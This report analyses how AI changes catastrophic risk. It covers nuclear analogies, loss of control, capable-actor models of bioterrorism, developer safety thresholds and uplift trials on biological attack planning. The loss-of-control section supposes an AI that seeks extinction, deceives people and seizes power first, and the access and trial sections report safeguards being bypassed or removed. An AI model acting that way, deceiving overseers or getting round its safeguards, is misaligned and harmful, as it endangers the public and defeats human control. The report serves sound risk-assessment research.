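How far AI has altered nuclear risk is disputed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting at which more than 60 specialists discussed the question. They saw little danger in using AI for research or maintenance, but extreme danger in using it to advise leaders during a crisis. One panellist observed that slow human diplomacy can calm a confrontation, so faster decisions could remove a safeguard. The federation also warns that AI might locate weapons a country had hidden to survive a first strike, which would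 tempt that country to use them early. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) also cites false alarms in early-warning systems as a risk.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that armed forces are spending billions on AI, but not to integrate it into nuclear decisions, and that China reserves the authority to launch for the chairman of its Central Military Commission alone. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will order a nuclear strike. It is less reassuring about hidden weapons, since an AI system that could find submarines would matter even if humans made every launch decision. In 2025, RAND researchers described six ways AI could lead to a major war, but thought it probably wouldn't.

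Analysts can reduce the problem in several ways, each with a drawback. They can use a record that ends before capable AI models existed, though for biological attacks that record is very thin. They can use forecasts made before ChatGPT, such as those from the 2022 tournament, though its participants were forecasting to 2100 and may have allowed for future AI when they estimated the risk from pathogens. Forecasters could also give two estimates of biological risk, one assuming that AI stops advancing at a stated level and one without that assumption. If analysts need only a yardstick, the natural extinction rate is the best choice, because AI cannot have influenced 200,000 years of human survival.

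### Where the nuclear analogy holds and fails

Much of the argument about nuclear comparisons concerns policy, not the size of the risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works typically justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies, and their mix of beneficial and dangerous uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also appeals to scale, and adds that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Shared intuitions make the comparison easy to follow, but they aren't evidence that it fits. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that people made the same comparison for earlier technologies that do no direct physical damage, and that scholars judged it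 misleading.

The analogy fails most clearly on controlling inputs. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can restrict access to both. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent. Advanced computer chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved them past export controls on a large scale, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist who wrote a background paper for the February meeting, adds that inspectors can define how much uranium or plutonium is significant for a weapon, but nobody can set a similar threshold for computing power because data and training methods also affect how dangerous a model is.

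Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, whereas a model that helps design medicines could also help someone make a neurotoxin. Private companies also dominate AI. By their count, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. They suggest borrowing from agreements that limit behaviour rather than technology, such as the American and Soviet rules for warships that meet at sea.

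These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear treaties would work for AI, but they don't affect whether an AI catastrophe could kill as many people as a nuclear war. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and notes that AI spreads far more easily. If the severity is similar and control is harder, the nuclear comparison makes AI look more manageable than it is.

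Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. People drafting an AI treaty can learn from that failure even if they don't think chips are like uranium.

Speed is another point of disagreement. In *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the economist Amar Bhidé argued that AI is less like nuclear weapons than like telephones or vaccines, which many people developed slowly. Panda takes a similar possibility seriously. When one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, five months after it had taken more than 300 bombers to burn Tokyo, the world knew that something had changed. AI may never have such a moment, and its effects may spread gradually,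 as electricity's did.

If Bhidé is right, there will be more time to notice problems and correct them. But gradual development does not limit how severe the harm could be. Genetic engineering also developed over decades, and an engineered virus could still spread around the world in weeks. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, takes the middle position that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter would kill through failed harvests over months or years, so the comparison allows for very severe harm that builds up indirectly.

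People often choose a comparator based on what they already believe AI will become. *Converging Risks* describes three camps. People who think AI is overhyped worry about fraud and wasted investment, those who see it as a normal technology compare it to steam or electricity, and those who expect autonomous systems more powerful than humans worry about losing control. The Federation of American Scientists wants policymakers to ask which historical cases a proposal relies on. Asking this won't settle who is right, but it can show that two people who appear to be arguing about nuclear history disagree about the future of AI.

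### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The Frontier Model Forum calls threats from autonomous AI behaviour "entirely novel", unlike CBRN and cyber threats, which have historical precedents.

A world without AI has no risk of losing control of AI, so the baseline is zero and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. There is no second estimate to subtract, so errors in the risk estimate cannot cancel out. Percentage increases are also undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. CBRN weapons can show how large a loss-of-control catastrophe might be, but not how likely it is.

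A RAND team used existing threats in roughly this way to study extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then asked whether an AI system that wanted to kill everyone could do it through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

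They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads. They considered pathogens a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could come close to total lethality, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make even those uninhabitable. People produce a greater mass of plastic than that each year.

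In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers extinction very hard to cause but not impossible, and thinks someone could build an AI with all four of these, perhaps by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not have to begin by killing everyone. It could take power first and then have unlimited time to do so. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and led the country to surrender. One surrender to a human army is weak evidence about AI, but the objection does identify a real limit of RAND's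 approach, which measures how hard the final step would be using methods humans already know. RAND also gives no reason why a very capable AI would restrict itself to three of those methods.

Both sides lack a precedent, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns against treating that as evidence of safety, because a threat that is hard to imagine need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a reason not to dismiss loss of control just because it is hard to imagine, but we can't use it to estimate the probability, because plenty of dangers that people struggled to imagine never arrived.

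### How audiences receive comparisons

A sound comparison can still mislead or anger the people who hear it. In their manual for chemical plant managers, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. This report adds the AI examples.

| Rank | Type of comparison in the manual | An equivalent for AI |
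|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, against a standard, or as estimated by different people | A new model and last year's model |
| 2 | Doing something and not doing it | Releasing a model and withholding it |
| 3 | One source of a harm and all sources of it | AI's share of total extinction risk |
| 4 | Risk and benefit, or other specific causes of the same harm | Extinction from AI and extinction from nuclear war |
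| 5 | Unrelated risks | AI catastrophe and car crashes |

The manual's lowest rank covers comparisons that ignore what people care about, including dread, catastrophic potential, and whether they chose the risk. By that standard, nuclear war is a better comparator for AI than driving, because it too is a dreaded catastrophe that most people have no say in. A comparison's rank also depends on its purpose. Estimating the risk of biological attack with and without a model's release belongs in the second rank, but mentioning biological attack only to make AI's risks look small ranks much lower.

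The ranking was based on experience rather than experiments, and it failed an early test. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups to judge 14 statements written for the manual as examples of its categories. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the predicted ranking. Slovic and colleagues replied that the test used only one scenario, a plant manager preparing to address a concerned community in a calm setting, and they expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with a hostile audience. Sandman later conceded that research had not confirmed all of the manual's conclusions, but he stood by its advice about the worst comparisons, especially for angry audiences. Public arguments about AI are often more heated than the setting tested, but the ranking is still best treated as a set of plausible guesses.

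In the asbestos experiment, the 30 mock jurors who first saw only the risk figure later saw the table of comparisons too. Of these, 21 lowered their rating of the risk and none raised it, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Jurors may have been reluctant to reverse a decision they had just made. A juror could also accept that the risk was small and still think the company had no right to impose it.

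The manual and the asbestos experiment dealt mainly with companies that wanted a risk to look small. The signatories of the 2023 statement made comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war to persuade people to take AI more seriously, so the findings may not apply to those comparisons.

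## How does it matter that individuals can use a dangerous capability?

The historical record of CBRN attacks comes from a time when very few people could carry out a large one. Only states have built nuclear weapons, and the man the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked in a government laboratory. If AI gives that ability to many more people, past attacks become a poor baseline for future ones, even if people are no more violent than before.

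### Actors, attempts and success

A simple model splits the risk into three terms:

expected successful attacks a year = capable actors × share who attempt × chance of success

Capable actors are the people or groups with enough knowledge, money and equipment to make a serious attempt. The share who attempt is the fraction of capable actors who try in a given year, and the chance of success is the chance that each attempt succeeds.

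Suppose 10,000 people could attempt a certain kind of attack, 1 in 100,000 of them tries each year, and 10% of attempts succeed. That gives 10,000 × 1/100,000 × 10% = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or about one a century. Then an AI model raises the number of people who could attempt the attack to 1,000,000. Most of the newcomers have little skill, so the average chance of success falls to 1%. That gives 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1% = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or about one a decade.

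The average attacker is now ten times less likely to succeed, but the pool of attackers is a hundred times larger, so the risk is ten times higher. The chance of at least one successful attack within ten years rises from about 10% to about 63%. If the original 10,000 experts are as dangerous as before, they still account for 0.01 successful attacks a year, and the newcomers, who posed no risk before, account for the other 0.09. A police force that watched only the experts would therefore miss nine-tenths of the risk.

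The terms can also affect one another. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that someone who expects a project to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. A tool that makes success more likely may therefore also lead to more attempts. Righetti also estimates that only about 8% of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort would continue for a year.

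### An estimate for biological attacks

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, used a six-term version of the model to estimate the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti compared the current risk with the risk in a hypothetical future where AI, with no new safeguards, enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them plan. The table gives Righetti's central figures, with 90% ranges in brackets.

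| Quantity | Baseline | With the hypothetical AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The pool grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumed that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are several times more likely to make an attempt than other science graduates, and most of the people added to the pool don't have one. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% for the smaller pool and 0.6% for the larger one, a sixfold increase. They had seen Righetti's figures, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

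The share of capable people who make an attempt is the least known of the three terms. Analysts can estimate the number of capable people from statistics on degrees and wealth, and they can study parts of the chance of success by experiment, but they can't run an experiment on how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti tried several indirect ways to estimate how often people would try. Past cases of people who sought biological agents suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. The rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate their presidents suggested 0.1. Some forecasters in a survey gave figures as high as 100, though Righetti suspects that they misread the question.

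Public records are a poor guide to this term because they may omit plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. Reported incidents involving the poison ricin have averaged about 0.3 a year in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure is above ten. Intentions also rise and fall over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s.

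An error in the estimated share of people who attempt to cause an epidemic multiplies the risks with and without AI by the same factor, so it changes the difference between them but not their ratio. If the share is ten times higher than Righetti assumed, the yearly risks become roughly 1.5% without AI and 10% with it. AI still raises the risk about sevenfold, but the increase is about 8.5 percentage points instead of 0.85. Someone who is unsure how many people want to cause an epidemic can therefore trust the ratio more than the difference. The opposite is true of an overlooked danger that adds the same risk with and without AI, because it distorts the ratio but leaves the difference unchanged.

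### Which barriers AI can lower

The model also helps explain why AI matters more for some weapons than for others. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* contrasts two extremes. Only a state or something like one could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

AI gives few more people the ability to build nuclear weapons, because the main barrier is getting the nuclear material. It can add more people who could make chemical and biological weapons, since these also take practical skill and organisation, though an attacker still needs equipment. Cyberattacks mostly take skill, so almost anyone with access to an AI model could become able to carry them out.

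These differences affect which baseline is fair. The nuclear record may still be a reasonable guide to nuclear terrorism in a world with AI, because the main barrier hasn't changed. The record of cyberattacks becomes outdated much faster. But having more hackers does not by itself make any one attack as deadly as a nuclear bomb, and the three-term model counts attacks, not deaths.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

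In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

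Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed the reason and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government might also have confiscated glass and batteries, but some would have remained. Even in the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon others, and the authorities keep order through constant surveillance and summary executions.

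Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
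- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The apocalyptic residual corresponds to the share of people who attempt mass destruction. In a world of about eight billion people, one in ten million is about 800 people. As long as almost none of them can build a bomb, they pose little danger, but if all of them can, they could destroy hundreds of cities. The threat of retaliation, which may restrain a government, has little effect on someone who is willing to die.

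Bostrom also shows how the ease of causing harm trades off against its severity. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could, in the same time, make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The number of capable actors is the same in both cases, so we can't judge whether a technology is tolerable from that number alone.

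Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making it easier for individuals to cause mass destruction, and warned about the downsides of relying on stronger government. The thought experiment shows that nuclear weapons were hard to make because of physics, not because people arranged it, but it gives no probability that biology or AI will turn out less fortunately.

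The possible remedies address different parts of the risk. Bostrom suggests that a few monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory owning a machine, which would limit the number of capable actors. He thinks that full protection would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Such surveillance would have its own dangers. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. This would help against every weapon at once, but nobody knows the size of the residual, so it would be hard to tell whether such a programme had worked.

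### When do weak actors become the main danger?

Individuals aren't automatically more dangerous than states just because there are more of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete. They assumed that weak actors are far more numerous than powerful ones (a power law) and that the chance of completing a step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest.

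They found that if an attack did occur, it would probably come from a powerful actor, even though there are many more weak ones. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. A weak actor has a 10% chance of completing each step, and a strong actor has a 90% chance. Each actor tries once.

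| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes by one strong actor | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.53 | Strong, by about 530 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 | Strong, by about 7 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | Weak, by a small margin |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 | Weak, by about 12 to 1 |

Each step removed makes the weak actors ten times more likely to succeed but barely helps the strong one, who could already complete it. An AI model that takes over several steps could therefore help amateurs a great deal while doing little for states.

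Sandberg and Nelson add that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint. If each of the 1,000 weak actors has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing one step, the expected number of successes among them is only 0.1, even if AI makes every other step certain. Help with the easy steps can therefore look impressive in a demonstration but add almost nothing to the risk. If a model later solves the hardest step, however, the risk could jump because the other barriers would already be gone.

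Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since written that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and examine the threats from states and terrorist groups too little. Al Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. The chain model supports their view as long as many hard steps remain. States have also gone much further than any terrorist in developing biological weapons. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the Soviet programme developed agents that were more virulent, resisted treatment and were harder to diagnose.

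### Two levels of attacker in Anthropic's policy

Some developers' safety frameworks treat weak and strong attackers separately. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of known chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and new biological weapons in the hands of experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a capability threshold for each.

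| | Basic technical background | Well-resourced team |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | For example, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| What the model makes possible | Significant help to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and use them | Developing new weapons without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
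| Severity | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's planned response | Filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users, tests for ways around the filters, and security controls | Protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, plus work with policymakers on the most worrying threats |

The threshold for people with basic training mainly concerns how many actors are capable, which could rise from thousands to millions. The threshold for well-resourced teams concerns far fewer actors, who would become more likely to succeed and able to do more damage. A single threshold could miss one of these changes, because a model might give graduates only knowledge that funded laboratories already have, or might help those laboratories but not graduates who lack equipment.

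The defences needed also depend on who the attackers are. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic theft of models once those models can help people who have basic training. For models that can replace a leading specialist, it recommends defences that can withstand well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, because it argues that the total risk also depends on what other developers do.

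Anthropic uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, to judge whether a team would otherwise need a leading specialist. Under a moving baseline, a developer could find that its model gave few additional actors the capability only because an earlier model had already given it to them.

### Access is partly a decision

A model's abilities set an upper limit on how many people it can make dangerous. Developers and governments decide who may use the model and with what safeguards, and those decisions determine how close the actual number comes to that limit.

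In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the US government later imposed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and exposed its underlying hacking ability. The government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first. The Amazon finding shows that a safeguard may leave more actors able to use a dangerous capability than its developer intended.

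One company's restriction also works only until someone else releases a similar model. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing bodies, found it significantly weaker than the leading models at cyber tasks. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to Forkast (2026), a trade news site. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), put its general ability at least four months behind the closed models, and more likely six.

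A delay of some months has limited but real value. In the invented case, keeping the pool at 10,000 people instead of 1,000,000 for six months prevents an expected 0.045 attacks. The delay is more valuable if defenders use it to close the weaknesses that the newcomers would have exploited.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot limited its next model in a different way, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

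Whether 81% counts as restraint depends on the baseline. It is lower than the figure for the version Moonshot chose not to release, and lower than the 85.7% Moonshot measured for an open model from its rival DeepSeek. But it is an increase of almost one and a half times over Moonshot's own previous model. Moonshot used freely available models as its baseline, since its stated aim was to avoid extending what they can do.

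Open release is also hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or add safeguards after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. People may also be able to modify an open model to restore some of the ability that its developer removed. The number of capable actors can therefore rise quickly after a release and is hard to reduce afterward.

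### Few attackers, frequent failures and better defences

The most common objection to worrying about individuals is that very few people want to kill at random on a huge scale. Terrorists usually want publicity or political change, and bombs are easier to make than pathogens. A contagious disease could also kill the attacker's own supporters, and Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. The COVID-19 pandemic doesn't appear to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

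The opposing view is that people haven't tried because they couldn't succeed. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits, and expects that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Righetti's interviewees pointed to doomsday cults and to people who believe humanity should not exist, but almost all the interviewees thought the motive was exceptionally rare.

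The concern would be weaker if the newcomers were much less willing to attack than the experts. It isn't enough that the motive is rare, because the model already includes that. If the newcomers in the invented case were a hundred times less willing than the experts, all 990,000 of them would add only about 9% to the risk instead of raising it tenfold. Biology specialists may well be more inclined to consider a biological attack, since they know it is possible, but evidence for a gap as large as a hundredfold is lacking.

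Another objection is that amateurs have little hope of succeeding where organised groups with money have failed, as Aum Shinrikyo did with biological weapons. Predictions that biology would soon be easy for amateurs also have a long history, and no mass-casualty attack by an amateur biologist has followed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of such fears, quotes a 2003 article's claim that home molecular laboratories were "not far off" and a 2008 article's scenario of people of average intelligence creating organisms in a garage.

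Those failures are good evidence that the chance of success has been low, but weaker evidence that it is negligible. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, twenty attempts would all fail 82% of the time. Terrorists also don't fail at every stage. A database cited by Righetti lists 581 attempts to obtain CBRN weapons, of which 263 succeeded, including 10 of the 48 by individuals who sought biological agents. Someone who obtains an agent is still far from being able to kill thousands with it, and the database probably misses many failures. The record also describes people who worked without capable AI, so it can be used as the baseline but not to estimate how much AI would change the result.

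For cyberattacks, the strongest objection is that defenders gain access too. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Once the owner fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, however many attackers there are. Under a restricted release, the selected organisations get help, but a small hospital or town council may get none.

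In the model, if the pool grows a hundredfold and the share who attempt stays the same, defenders must cut the chance of success a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1% in the invented case, to keep the risk where it was. That may be possible for software, where one fix can protect millions of computers if their owners install it. It is harder in biology, where a vaccine must go through trials, factories have to make it, and people have to accept it, while the disease continues to spread.

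## What have tests of AI's help to attackers found?

Uplift trials compare people who have a particular AI model with a control group without it. The control group's performance is the baseline, so the same model can look very helpful if the control group has only a search engine and useless if the control group has a rival model.

Most trials give the control group ordinary internet access. Anthropic chose this baseline because it is the alternative an attacker could most easily get. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main name for such studies because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity estimated, or whether the AI helped or hindered.

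Two trials published in 2024 found no clear effect. RAND randomly assigned small teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a chatbot from the summer of 2023. The plans were about equally viable (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time if the chatbot made no difference). OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

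### Trials of written attack plans

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the results of a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70× and 2.53×.

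Those ratios are less precise than they look. Even if the control group's 25% were exact, the margin of error would put Opus 4 anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times the baseline. The baseline is also an average over only about ten people. If the true figure were 20%, the ratio would be about 3.2, and if it were 30%, the ratio would be 2.1. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the threshold for stronger safeguards, and a trial this small can't show whether the model exceeded it. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

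A higher score also doesn't mean a proportionally higher chance of success. All the participants made critical errors. A plan that earns 63% of the points but contains one critical error will fail, just like a plan that earns 25%, unless the attacker notices the error and corrects it.

In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons background 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would have guaranteed failure. Twelve people with Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, while ten people with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The Mythos group's protocols were significantly better than those of a control group of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best had two fatal errors.

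Ten other biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. This trial had no control group, so graders compared the plans with those people had produced using earlier models. They judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. Both the graders and specialists who tested the model separately noted that it often elaborated on a bad idea instead of challenging it.

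Ten failures, like a few years without a catastrophe, rule out little, because they are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. This matters because developers rely on such failures when they argue that a model is safe. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found that most of the case for safety depended on the model's shortcomings in tests run with people.

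Amazon ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used a traditional search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model's help.

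Gupta and colleagues called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer met it. An attacker with a better radiological plan would still need radioactive material.

The chemical results show why the control group is so important. Specialists judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, so an evaluator who looked only at the quality of its answers would have rated the two dangers about equally. But people with the model did not write materially better chemical plans than people with a search engine.

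The chemical plans did improve on some operational measures when people revised them with the model, so "no material uplift" doesn't mean no uplift. The rule would also miss a model that helped people start a plan but couldn't improve a finished one.

### When the control group also has AI

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a different baseline, the open models already available. Reflection was about to release an open-weight model, Beam, and wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from those models. The company gave Beam to ten people without a scientific education and Kimi K3 to ten others. Both groups had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus.

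The Kimi group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but the median in both groups was zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and without that person the Kimi average falls to about 1.1. The trial therefore gives slight evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which is what Reflection needed to know to decide whether to release Beam.

Reflection AI went further and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because everyone in it worked with AI. The low scores show that most of these novices made no progress in five hours with either model. But if people with only the internet would all have scored zero, even the Kimi group's low average score would be an improvement over that baseline.

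### Written biology tests

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was less clear whether a novice could use the model's knowledge.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with 57 novices. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks either with AI or without it. People working without AI could use the internet. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The table gives average scores on four of the tests.

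| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The two ratios are close when accuracy is low but diverge as it rises. For example, an increase from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds but raises accuracy by only 60%.

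The long virology task, where AI brought no gain, is an exception. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the paper that described the method, so the control group did not have to find it. The researchers suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, though the task also had other problems, including a missing section in the instructions. If that explanation is right, AI's measured benefit depends partly on how much searching researchers have already done for the control group.

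Almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But the study used only questions and computer tasks, so it measured knowledge and design skills, not whether anyone could do the physical work.

### The laboratory trial

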